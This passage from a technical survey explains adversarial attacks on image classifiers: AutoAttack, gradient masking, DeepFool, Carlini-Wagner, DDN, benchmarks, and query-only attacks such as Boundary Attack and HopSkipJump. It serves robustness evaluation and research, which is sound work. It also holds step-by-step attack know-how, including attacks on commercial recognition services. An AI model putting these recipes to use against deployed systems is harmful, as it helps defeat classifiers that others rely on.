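The first step size is 2ε, long enough to cross the ε-ball from one side to the other. The algorithm then reviews its progress at fixed checkpoints. In a run of 100 iterations, these come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, so reviews are rare during the early search and frequent later. At each checkpoint it halves the step size if either of these conditions holds:

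- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint increased the loss.
- The best loss has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size was not halved there.

After halving the step size, the search restarts from the best point found, because short steps are most useful near a good candidate. Each update also includes momentum, combining three quarters of the new step with a quarter of the previous move.

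On the one-pixel image, the first step of 0.8 takes the pixel to the limit at 0.4. The gradient then points back, and plain PGD with the same step size would return to 0. With momentum, the pixel moves to 0.4 − 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.2, in the middle of the wrong-class region. Landing exactly in the middle is a coincidence of these numbers, but halving the step size twice, to 0.2, would also have brought the pixel there.

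Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with the best of six ordinary versions of PGD on each of the 43 networks. Auto-PGD gave the lower robust accuracy on 32 of them with cross-entropy, 37 with the logit margin and 35 with DLR. The average gain was only one to two points, less than the gain from replacing cross-entropy. The main benefit is that users don't have to tune the step size for each model, which removes the risk of tuning it badly.

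### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein combined two versions of Auto-PGD with two existing attacks that work differently, and called the combination AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if it survives all four parts:

- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy** looks for any wrong class, in one run of 100 iterations.
- **Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR** aims in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores, with 100 iterations for each.
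- **Targeted FAB** looks for the smallest perturbation that leads to each of the same nine classes.
- **Square Attack** changes the image at random and keeps the changes that help, using up to 5,000 queries and no gradients.

The parts fail on different models, as four of the CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's tests show. The budget is 8/255 for the Mądry and Pang networks and 0.031, almost the same, for the other two. The figures are robust accuracies in per cent.

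| Defence | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8 | 44.3 | 44.8 | 53.1 | 44.0 | 47.0 |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 79.7 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 43.2 |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 35.8 | 0.0 | 31.4 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0 | 32.3 | 79.3 | 20.4 | 18.5 | 52.4 |

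On the first network, the three gradient attacks give robust accuracies within one percentage point of each other. On Pang and colleagues' network, changing the attack's loss lowers robust accuracy from 89.5% to zero. On Xiao and colleagues' network, a gradient-free attack beats every gradient attack, so the gradients must be misleading.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published networks. For 48 of them, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, by more than ten points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. For the other network, it came within 0.03 points of a result that had taken 180 restarts of 200 iterations each. On nine networks with a random component, a version that averaged the gradient over 20 draws also gave lower robust accuracy than reported every time.

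Croce and Hein recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as proof of robustness. RobustBench, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers, still relies on it, although Scionis and colleagues used ensembles of minimum-norm attacks to match or exceed AutoAttack's results on most defences.

### Gradient masking

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients don't help an attacker find adversarial examples, even though such examples exist. The attack can stall while the boundary is still just as close to the image. Masking can happen by accident, as when cross-entropy gradients vanish, but some defences cause it deliberately.

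In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 whose creators claimed robustness against white-box attacks without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. Attacks tailored to each of these seven defeated six completely within the budgets that the original papers had set. The seventh, Defense-GAN, was partly defeated, with the attack succeeding on 45% of MNIST images.

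They found three causes of masking. The table gives an example of each on test images with an L-infinity budget of 0.031.

| Cause | Example | Accuracy in the original paper | Accuracy under the tailored attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients that don't exist or are wrong | Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Gradients that change at random | Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
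| Gradients that vanish or explode in long computations | PixelDefend | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. On a ten-step scale, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small change in the pixel usually changes no digits, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran the real encoding on the forward pass, but computed the gradient as if each digit changed gradually. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but following it for many steps still moves the image across the boundary. The encoded network's accuracy under attack was 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training gave without the encoding, so the encoding had made the network weaker.

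One attack on the random-resizing defence averaged the gradient over many random draws and moved the image in the average direction. The defence's creators had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible", but it reduced accuracy to zero, even when an image counted as misclassified only if the network got it wrong ten times out of ten.

PixelDefend uses a generative model to clean up the image before classifying it, and this computation is so long that its gradients are useless to an attacker. The group again replaced the backward pass with a simpler approximation. Two defences didn't rely on gradient masking. One was the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, with which the classifier still got 47% of CIFAR-10 images right under attack. The claim for the other was much weaker, and it also held up.

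Athalye and colleagues listed five warning signs of masking:

- One-step attacks do better than iterated ones.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

None of these signs could appear if the white-box attack were working properly. Thermometer encoding showed the second sign in its creators' own results, where adversarial examples made on another network reduced accuracy to 67% while the white-box attack left it at 80%. But a defence can show none of the signs and still mask its gradients. Researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test, and Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*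 that it can't rule out gradient masking in defences that add random noise to the network.

An adaptive attack, which an evaluator designs with full knowledge of the finished defence, is a more demanding test. Tramèr and colleagues later attacked thirteen more defences this way with the same outcome, according to *TriShieldRAG* (2026), a paper on defending systems that answer questions from retrieved documents.

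### Recent evaluation failures

Better attacks have not stopped developers from overestimating robustness, partly because implementations of the same attack can differ. Cinà and colleagues scored 102 attack implementations by how close each came to the best results any of them achieved across all budgets. On CIFAR-10, Auto-PGD scored 90.9% in one library and 26% in another. They attribute such gaps to details like the number of restarts or the choice of loss. A developer who used the weaker implementation of a respected attack could therefore get a badly inflated robustness figure.

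Rounding errors also still cause masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes classifiers for images of paper ballots whose predictions were so confident that the gradients of two of the networks rounded to zero. On a third network, Auto-PGD's success rate did not rise steadily with the budget, which is the fifth warning sign. A modified DLR loss overcame the problem. The standard DLR formula needs a third logit, so it had to be modified for a two-class classifier anyway.

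Weaker tests are also still in use. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that a CIFAR-10 network trained with a fast one-step method kept 51.3% accuracy under 50-step PGD at a budget of 8/255, but only 42.4% under AutoAttack. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities besides accuracy, uses the fast gradient sign method and PGD because AutoAttack pushed nearly every network without robust training below 10%. The weaker attacks do separate these networks, but the differences reflect resistance to weak attacks and are little evidence of whether any of the networks would withstand a determined attacker.

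Defences that clean the image before classification are especially hard to test because the attacker needs correct gradients through the cleaning step. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites work by Kassis and colleagues on cleaning with diffusion models, which remove noise from an image over many steps. They found that the usual software computed the wrong gradients through these steps and supplied a corrected version. The review also cites Li and colleagues, who found that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, can mask gradients under some training settings.

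However, a high score under attack sometimes reflects real robustness. *Keep It Real* (2025) tested defences that compress and reconstruct the image before classifying it. One defence, Hyperprior, masked its gradients and proved vulnerable to adaptive attacks. Another, which reconstructed images with more realistic detail, lost little accuracy under the same attacks. The attack that used the defence's true gradients was the strongest or nearly the strongest, as expected if the gradients aren't masked. But at a budget of 16/255, an attack that used approximate gradients sometimes did better, so this defence may also mask its gradients somewhat when the perturbation is large.

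## How is the nearest point of the boundary found?

A fixed-budget attack tests whether the boundary lies within ε of an image, while a minimum-norm attack must find the distance to it. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018) explain why finding the distance is harder in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*. An attacker can keep a perturbation within a size limit by projecting it back, as PGD does, but no such simple operation puts an image on the wrong side of a network's boundary. Minimum-norm attacks therefore treat the boundary as flat, add a penalty for correct answers, or adjust the budget as they search.

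### DeepFool

For a flat boundary, the L2 distance is the logit margin divided by the length of its gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, applied this formula repeatedly to networks whose boundaries curve. At each step, the attack replaces the margin g with a flat approximation at the current point and jumps to the nearest place where the approximation reaches zero:

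xₖ₊₁ = xₖ − g(xₖ) ∇g(xₖ) / ‖∇g(xₖ)‖₂².

If the image is still on the correct side, the attack computes a new approximation at the image's current position and moves it again. With a single pixel, this is Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. In the one-pixel example with g(x) = 10(x − 0.2)² − 0.05, the true boundary is at x = 0.1293, and DeepFool approaches it quickly.

| Jumps so far | Pixel value x | Margin g(x) | Slope of g | Length of next jump |
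|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3500 | −4.00 | 0.0875 |
| 1 | 0.0875 | 0.0766 | −2.25 | 0.0340 |
| 2 | 0.1215 | 0.0116 | −1.57 | 0.0074 |
| 3 | 0.1289 | 0.0005 | −1.42 | 0.0004 |

The jumps get shorter as the margin shrinks, so the user doesn't have to choose a step size. But g curves upwards, so every jump lands slightly short of the boundary, and the pixel would approach it forever without crossing. Moosavi-Dezfooli and co-authors therefore multiply the total perturbation by 1.02. After three jumps, this overshoot moves the pixel to 0.1315, where the margin is −0.003 and the classifier is wrong.

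With several classes, the attack estimates the distance to each wrong class k separately. Writing z for the logits and y for the true class, the estimate is

(z_y − z_k) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_k‖₂.

It then jumps towards the class with the smallest estimate, which may not be the class with the second-highest logit. In the earlier dog example, the gap between the logits is 2 for "wolf" and 5 for "cat". If the gradients of those gaps have lengths 1 and 5, the estimated distances are 2 for "wolf" and 1 for "cat", so the attack moves towards "cat". It repeats the comparison after every jump. For an L-infinity attack, the denominator becomes the L1 norm of the gradient, and the jump changes every value by the same amount.

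In tests on digits, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, DeepFool usually needed fewer than three jumps. Its average perturbation on GoogLeNet was 0.19% of the image's L2 length, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the other method had to use one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them. The minimum-norm search of Szegedy and colleagues is a fairer comparison. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took over 50 seconds per image to find perturbations of 2.4%, while DeepFool found perturbations of 2.3% in about one second.

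DeepFool is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. Each step takes the shortest route from the current point, not from the original image, so when the boundary is curved, the steps can drift sideways and add up to a larger perturbation than necessary.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Szegedy and colleagues had combined the two aims of the attacker, a small perturbation and a wrong answer, into one quantity to minimise. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, published at a conference the following year, kept this idea but replaced the loss. When any wrong class will do, their L2 attack solves

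minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · max(g(x + δ), −κ).

The first term keeps the perturbation small. The second is a penalty, weighted by c, that falls with the margin until the wrong class leads by κ. With κ = 0, the penalty disappears as soon as the image crosses the boundary, leaving only the first term, which pulls the image back towards the original.

On the one-pixel image, the attack minimises x² + c · max(g(x), 0). With c = 0.1, the minimum is at x = 0.1, where the margin is still 0.05, so the attack fails. For any c above about 0.183, however large, the minimum is at the boundary. On real images, though, a very large c can make the search end at a distant part of the boundary, because the first gradient steps follow the direction in which the margin falls fastest and the distance term barely affects them.

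Carlini and Wagner found that the smallest c that works is usually a good choice. On MNIST, it gave a perturbation within 5% of the one from the best c in 70% of cases, and within 30% in 98%. The attack finds this value by binary search, rerunning the whole minimisation for each c it tries. It can't use the same c for every image, because the best c ranged from 2⁻¹¹ to 2⁵ across MNIST digits when Rony and colleagues ran the attack.

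Carlini and Wagner tried seven losses, and the best gave perturbations about a third as large as the worst, cross-entropy. Its gradient averaged 2⁻²⁰ at the original image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example, so a weight c large enough to start the search was about half a million times too large by the end. The logit margin changes at a much steadier rate, so a single c can suit the whole search.

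The attack writes each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searches over w. This expression always lies between 0 and 1, so pixel values stay valid without clipping.

The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest entry of the perturbation, so a gradient step reduces that entry while another grows past it, and the search goes back and forth between them. For the L-infinity version, Carlini and Wagner therefore penalised every entry above a threshold, and lowered the threshold by 10% each time all entries were below it.

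Carlini and Wagner used their attack to test defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's softened output probabilities. At the defense's strongest setting, an earlier attack had succeeded on only 0.5% of MNIST images. The Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded on all of them, and the distance it found had almost no correlation with the strength of the setting. Distillation had made the logits about 100 times larger, so the gradients that most earlier attacks used rounded to zero. It had also moved the boundary a little farther from the images, raising the average L2 distance from 1.36 to 1.7 on MNIST and from 0.17 to 0.36 on CIFAR-10, but this was far too little to explain the earlier attack's low success rate.

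### Adjusting the radius during the search

Running a full minimisation for every value of c is slow. Rony and colleagues avoid the penalty altogether with an attack called Decoupled Direction and Norm, or DDN. It gives the perturbation a fixed length at each step, searches for a good direction at that length, and changes the length according to whether the image currently fools the network:

1. Take a step in the direction that raises the cross-entropy loss fastest. The gradient sets only the direction of the step, so it doesn't matter if the gradient is very small.
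2. If the network misclassified the image before this step, reduce the allowed length, or radius, by 5%. Otherwise increase it by 5%.
3. Rescale the perturbation to exactly the new radius, and clip any invalid pixel values.
4. Repeat, and return the smallest perturbation that worked.

On the one-pixel image, the direction is fixed, so only the radius matters. A search that starts at a radius of 0.2 is already in the wrong-class region, so it shrinks the radius nine times, to 0.126, which is just short of the boundary. It then grows the radius to 0.1324, where the classifier is wrong again, and continues to alternate between the two sides. Each shrink-and-grow pair multiplies the radius by 0.95 × 1.05 = 0.9975, so the successful values fall slowly towards 0.1293.

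The 5% reduction also comes from a calculation. A hundred reductions of 5% shrink a radius of 1 to about 0.006, or one and a half grey levels. That is small enough to find an adversarial example that differs from the original by one level in one pixel, if such an example exists.

On MNIST, 100 steps of DDN found perturbations within 5% of those that the Carlini-Wagner attack found with about 54,000 gradient computations. On 1,000 ImageNet images, DDN took under ten minutes and the Carlini-Wagner attack over 35 hours. DDN's perturbations were also smaller there, with an average L2 length of 0.38 compared with 0.47, although it needed 300 steps to succeed on every image.

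DDN works only for L2. The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), which Pintor and colleagues published in 2021, extends the idea to L0, L1 and L-infinity. After a success, FMN shrinks the radius to just below the length of the smallest successful perturbation so far, and after a failure it expands the radius. These changes get smaller during the run, so the search becomes finer near the end. Scionis and colleagues later applied the same rule to Auto-PGD, the strongest ordinary fixed-budget attack, to create a minimum-norm attack called APGD-min.

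FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, has no radius to adjust. Croce and Hein introduced it in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). Like DeepFool, it treats the boundary as flat at the current point, but it also pulls each step towards the original image, which limits the sideways drift. Once the image crosses the boundary, FAB moves it part of the way back to the original and continues from there. It works with the L1, L2 and L-infinity norms.

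### Changing as few values as possible

An L0 attack needs a different approach because the L0 norm counts altered pixel values. Changing an already altered value from 0.30 to 0.31 leaves the count the same, so the count has no useful gradient. Carlini and Wagner instead ran their L2 attack on all the pixels, restored the pixel that contributed least to the wrong answer, and repeated the attack on the remaining pixels until it failed.

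σ-zero, which Cinà, Villani and colleagues published in 2025, replaces the count with a smooth formula:

Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ), summed over all the values in the image.

With σ = 0.001, a change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to the total and a change of 0.001 adds only 0.001. The total is close to a count, but it has a gradient the attack can follow. σ-zero also sets changes smaller than a threshold to zero. It raises the threshold while the network misclassifies the image and lowers it when the network doesn't, much as DDN shrinks and expands its radius.

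### Upper bounds and exact distances

Any of these attacks can miss a closer part of the boundary, so the distance it returns is only an upper bound on the true distance. A weak attack can give a very loose bound.

Rony and colleagues tested three MNIST networks with three attacks. The table shows the robust accuracy (in per cent) that each attack implies at an L2 budget of 1.5.

| Attack | No defence | Trained by Mądry and colleagues | Trained by Rony and colleagues |
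|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 81.8 | 93.1 | 92.7 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 42.1 | 73.0 | 88.0 |
| DDN, 1,000 steps | 45.2 | 69.9 | 87.6 |
| Smallest perturbation from any of the three | 40.8 | 67.3 | 87.2 |

DeepFool alone would have overstated the undefended network's robust accuracy by 41 points. It would also have put Mądry and colleagues' network slightly ahead of the other defended network, whereas the three attacks together put it 20 points behind. Mądry and colleagues had trained their network against L-infinity attacks, so an L2 test puts it at a disadvantage. Taking the smallest perturbation that any of the three attacks finds for each image improves the estimate, but the result is still an upper bound.

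Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had seen a similar error in measurements with the fast gradient sign method. They retrained a CIFAR-10 network on adversarial examples and tracked its robustness with both that method and DeepFool. The fast gradient sign method overestimated the improvement and missed an initial loss of robustness that DeepFool detected.

An exact verifier proves that no adversarial example exists within a given distance of an image. Many networks are built from units that output their input when it is positive and zero otherwise. For any fixed choice of which units are on, the network is linear and the distance is easy to calculate. But 300 units can be on or off in 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Verifiers rule out most combinations in groups, yet their running time can still grow exponentially with the number of units.

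Reluplex (Katz et al., 2017) verified aircraft-control networks with 300 units each. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) verified some image networks with over 100,000 units, largely because most of those units couldn't switch on or off within the small budget. Exact verification is therefore practical for small networks and for some larger ones whose training makes the proof easier. It is still impractical for ordinary ImageNet networks at the usual budgets, so their evaluators have to rely on attacks.

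### Ranking the attacks

If the true distances are unknown, an evaluator can only compare attacks with one another, and published comparisons disagree. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner reported that DeepFool's perturbations were five times as large as their own attack's (0.85 versus 0.17). Rony and colleagues used the same network design and found a gap of only 16%. On ImageNet, they found that DeepFool's perturbations were smaller than Carlini-Wagner's (0.38 versus 0.47). The two groups used different implementations of DeepFool, which may explain much of the difference.

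AttackBench, the benchmark that Cinà and colleagues used to score 102 implementations, runs every attack on the same nine networks with the same number of queries. It keeps the best perturbation from each run, whereas some libraries return only the last. For each image, it then takes the smallest perturbation that any attack found. The robustness-perturbation curve from these distances is the "attack frontier", the lowest curve that all the attacks together can produce. An attack's optimality index measures how close its own curve comes to the frontier:

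index = (F − A) / (F − B).

A is the area under the attack's curve and B is the area under the frontier. F is what the area under the attack's curve would be if the attack had failed on every image that the network originally classified correctly. All three areas are measured from a budget of zero to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero accuracy.

For example, suppose a network misclassifies one of five images from the start, and the smallest distances found for the other four are 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 1.4. The frontier's area is the average distance, (0 + 0.2 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 1.4)/5 = 0.52. An attack that failed on all four images would have an area of 0.8 × 1.4 = 1.12. An attack that returns 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.4 has an area of 0.58, so its index is (1.12 − 0.58)/(1.12 − 0.52) = 0.54/0.60, or 90%.

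An index of 100% means only that no other attack in the pool did better. If someone adds a stronger attack that lowers the last distance from 1.4 to 1.0, the older attack's index falls to 83%, although its perturbations haven't changed. If every attack in the pool misses the same weakness, the weakness won't show up in the index.

In the AttackBench tests, σ-zero, DDN, Auto-PGD and PDPGD performed best on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. PDPGD uses a penalty, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does, but it updates the penalty's weight during a single search instead of restarting the search for each weight.

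### Combining attacks

No single attack finds the smallest perturbation for every image, so Scionis and colleagues combined attacks into ensembles. They tested 30 robust models, 20 for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, on 1,000 images for each model and norm. They used 17 models to decide how many queries each attack should get. Starting from an empty ensemble, they repeatedly gave more queries to whichever attack raised the average index most per added query. The options included ordinary runs, restarts from random points and runs aimed at particular wrong classes. They then tested ensembles with totals of 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image on the other 13 models.

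AutoAttack doesn't return a distance for each image, so to compare it with the ensembles, the group ran it at ten budgets for each model and joined the results with straight lines. The table shows how the 12,000-query ensembles did on the 13 held-out models.

| | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models on which the ensemble matched or exceeded AutoAttack's index over the whole curve | 13 | 12 | 10 |
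| Models on which it matched or exceeded AutoAttack at the usual single budget | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Average robust accuracy at that budget, compared with AutoAttack | 0.6 points lower | 1.5 points lower | 0.2 points higher |

Lower robust accuracy means a stronger attack. The whole-curve comparison somewhat favours the ensembles, because the group designed them to maximise the index and built the frontier from the same pool of attacks. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack for single-budget comparisons, so it has the advantage there. The results support the ensembles for L2, where they lowered one ImageNet model's robust accuracy from 20.3% to 15.5%. For L-infinity, the norm most of these defences trained against, AutoAttack is slightly better at the usual budget.

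More queries brought diminishing returns. Tripling them from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average L2 index on the held-out models from 98.8% to 99.6%. AutoAttack used between 192 and 7,006 queries per image, depending on which of these models and which norm was tested, but produced only one point on the curve.

Scionis and colleagues suggest that an evaluator can reject a new defence without further tests if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000. Extra queries can only lower the new defence's measured curve further. This reasoning is sound only if the established defence's measured curve is close to its true one, since a stronger attack might lower that curve too. The pool also contains only white-box gradient attacks, so it can badly overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients.

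### Why the ranking of defences depends on the budget

Robust accuracy at ε doesn't measure how far beyond ε the boundary lies, so the curves of two models can cross. One model may have most of its distances just above ε, while another has fewer distances above ε but much larger ones. The first model then has higher robust accuracy at ε, and the second has higher robust accuracy at a larger budget.

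Under L2 attacks, the ranking of two CIFAR-10 models depends on the attack budget. Maini and colleagues trained the first model against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, and Wang and colleagues trained the second against L-infinity attacks only. At the usual budget of 0.5, AutoAttack left the first with 58.9% robust accuracy and the second with 71.1%. Their accuracy curves cross at a larger budget, and the first model does slightly better when measured over the whole range.

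To rank defences without choosing a budget, Scionis and colleagues divide the area under each model's curve by the area under the curve of a hypothetical ideal model. For each image, the ideal model has the largest boundary distance measured on any of the real models. The first model scores 60.4% and the second 59.5%. Like the attack index, this score depends on the pool, and adding one very robust model would lower all the other models' scores. It also gives equal weight to every budget up to the point where the ideal model fails, including budgets at which people could easily see the changes. A defender who cares about a specific budget still needs to check the curve at that budget.

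The choice of norm can change a ranking even more. A CIFAR-10 model that Gowal and colleagues trained against L-infinity attacks ranked first of 20 under L-infinity and 16th under L2.

### What the smallest perturbation gives up

A minimum-norm attack ends just past the boundary, where the top two classes almost tie. DeepFool leaves the one-pixel image with a margin of −0.003, which in a two-class classifier gives the wrong class a probability of only 50.1%. Moving the pixel back by about half a grey level would restore the correct prediction, so rounding to whole grey levels can undo such an attack. Some defences exploit this by checking whether small changes to an image alter the prediction.

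Attackers can gain a safety margin by using a larger perturbation. For the one-pixel image, the classifier is most confident in its wrong answer at x = 0.2, which requires a change 55% larger than the minimum. In the Carlini-Wagner attack, the parameter κ controls this trade-off.

Carlini and Wagner measured how the extra confidence affects whether a perturbation computed on one model also fools another. They trained two MNIST networks on separate halves of the training images. As they raised κ from 0 to 20, the share of adversarial examples that also fooled the second network rose steadily to nearly 100%. When the second network used defensive distillation, they had to raise κ to 40 to get the same result.

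## How can the boundary be crossed without the model's gradients?

An attacker who can only query someone else's model, submitting one image per query, can't run the backward pass that most of the attacks described so far need. Their alternatives depend on what the model returns, which may be a score for every class or only the winning label. Sometimes the attacker can't query the model at all and has to prepare the perturbation elsewhere.

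### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the model returns scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient by finite differences. They change a pixel value slightly, submit the image again, and divide the change in score by the change in value. In the earlier one-pixel example, the margin is 0.35 at x = 0 and 0.311 at x = 0.01, so the estimated slope is (0.311 − 0.35)/0.01 = −3.9, close to the true slope of −4.

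The most direct way to estimate the gradient is to query the model twice for each value in the image, once with the value raised and once with it lowered. A single gradient for a 224 × 224 colour image then takes 301,056 queries. ZOO, an early attack of this kind, needed over two million queries per ImageNet image on average, according to *Hybrid Batch Attacks* (Suya, Chi and colleagues, 2019).

Later attacks save queries by changing all the values at once in a random direction. The change in score gives the slope in that direction, and averaging over several directions gives a rough gradient, which the attacker can use in PGD or the Carlini-Wagner attack. AutoZOOM, which estimates gradients this way, can use as few as two queries per step. Other attacks, such as SimBA and the Square Attack in AutoAttack, use trial and error instead of estimating a gradient. SimBA adds a small pattern to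 the image or subtracts it, and keeps the change if the true class's score falls.

### A random walk along the boundary

An attacker who sees only labels learns much less than one who sees scores. Almost every small change to an ordinary image leaves its label the same, so the attacker can't tell which changes bring the boundary closer. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, solved this problem with the Boundary Attack, which starts with an image that already has a wrong label, however different it looks, and moves it towards the original. The starting image is random noise if any wrong class will do, or a real image of the target class if the attacker wants a particular one.

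The attack then repeats three steps:

1. Move the image a short way in a random sideways direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and submit it.
2. If the label is still wrong, move the image slightly towards the original and submit it again.
3. Keep the new image if its label is still wrong. Otherwise go back to the previous one and try another direction.

The attack also uses the sideways moves to check whether its steps are the right length. When the boundary is nearly flat over the length of a step, about half of the random sideways moves stay on the wrong side. If far fewer do, the attack shortens its steps. It adjusts the moves towards the original in a similar way, and has converged when those moves shrink to almost nothing.

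On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the Boundary Attack's median perturbation was about 15% longer than DeepFool's and a third shorter than the Carlini-Wagner attack's. But the Boundary Attack used 1.2 million queries per image, while DeepFool needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and the Carlini-Wagner attack 16,000 of each. Making a perturbation too small to notice took far fewer queries than reaching the minimum. In one targeted example, the image clearly looked like a cat to people after about 10,000 queries, but the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

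The attack uses no gradients, so masking them doesn't stop it. Brendel and colleagues tried it on networks trained with defensive distillation, where the fast gradient sign method failed completely. The Boundary Attack succeeded with perturbations 8% longer than on the undefended network for MNIST and about 50% longer for CIFAR-10. The researchers also attacked two commercial models that recognise brands and celebrities. These were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered images had slightly visible noise.

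### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack learns little from a rejected move except that it should try another. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, designed an attack that uses the rejected moves too. Each round has three steps:

1. **Find the boundary.** Search along the straight line between the misclassified image and the original. Submit the midpoint, keep the half of the line where the label changes, and repeat until the remaining piece is tiny.
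2. **Estimate a direction.** Submit random points close to the boundary point, about 100 in the first round and more later. Add up the directions that gave a wrong label and subtract those that gave the correct one. The result points roughly straight into the wrong region.
3. **Take a step.** Move in that direction, halving the step until the label is wrong. The next round's search then brings the image back to the boundary.

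The step takes the image farther from the original, but the search back toward the original then finds a boundary point closer than the previous one. Suppose an image has only two values, the original is at (0, 0), and the boundary is the vertical line where the first value is 3. The attack has reached the boundary at (3, 4), a distance of 5. In the first round, it tries a step as long as the current distance, which takes the image to (8, 4). The line back to the original crosses the boundary at (3, 1.5), a distance of 3.35. With perfect direction estimates, the next two rounds shorten the distance to 3.11 and 3.05, close to the minimum possible distance of 3.

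The random points are informative only if the current image is very close to the boundary. In 150,528 dimensions, a random step typically moves only 1/388 of its length towards or away from the boundary, so if the image is even slightly off the boundary, nearly all the points around it are on the same side. The table shows this for a flat boundary.

| Distance from the boundary, as a share of the sampling radius | Share of nearby points that get the other label |
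|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1/388, or 0.26% | 16% |
| 1/194, or 0.52% | 2.3% |
| 1% | 0.005%, or one in 19,000 |

If the point were 1% of the sampling radius away from the boundary, a hundred queries would almost always return the same label and reveal nothing about the direction. Chen and colleagues chose the precision of the search to prevent this. For an image of this size, their L2 formulas keep the point's distance from the boundary within 1/388 of the radius, which takes about 26 queries per search.

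Those formulas also make the sampling radius so small that the nearby points differ by far less than one grey level, so the formulas suit a model that accepts unrounded values. An attacker who has to upload 8-bit files needs a larger radius, which makes the estimate less accurate because the boundary is curved.

Even exactly on the boundary, each query gives only one of two answers. A formula in Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, shows how slowly these answers add up. With q random directions at right angles to one another in n dimensions, the estimate and the true direction have an average squared cosine of

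(1 + 2(q − 1)/π) / n.

With 100 labels and 150,528 values, the cosine is about 0.02, so the estimate is 89 degrees off. This cosine is eight times that of a single random direction, but raising it to 0.5 would take about 59,000 labels. HopSkipJump therefore makes slight progress over many rounds instead of finding the exact direction.

Chen and colleagues compared it with the Boundary Attack on ResNet networks, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. The table gives median L2 distances.

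| Images and aim | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, any wrong class | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
| | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |
| ImageNet, chosen wrong class | Boundary Attack | 87.49 | 82.91 | 40.92 |
| | HopSkipJump | 71.99 | 38.79 | 10.95 |

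On ImageNet, a distance of 0.84 corresponds to a typical change of about half a grey level per pixel value, and a distance of 72 to about 47 levels. When aiming for a chosen wrong class, HopSkipJump matched the distances of white-box attacks on CIFAR-10 after 5,000 to 10,000 queries, but its distances on ImageNet were still larger than theirs after 25,000.

### Later label-only attacks

*Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) divides label-only attacks into those that search at random, like the Boundary Attack, and those that estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary, like HopSkipJump. Several successors to HopSkipJump get more from each estimate. QEBA searches a smaller space, such as that of smooth patterns. Cutting the dimensions from 150,528 to 9,408 quadruples the expected cosine between the estimated and true directions, as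 long as the true direction lies in the smaller space. CGBA searches along a semicircle that is certain to meet the boundary, even where the boundary curves. In 2025, *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* still named CGBA and its variant CGBA-H as the state of the art.

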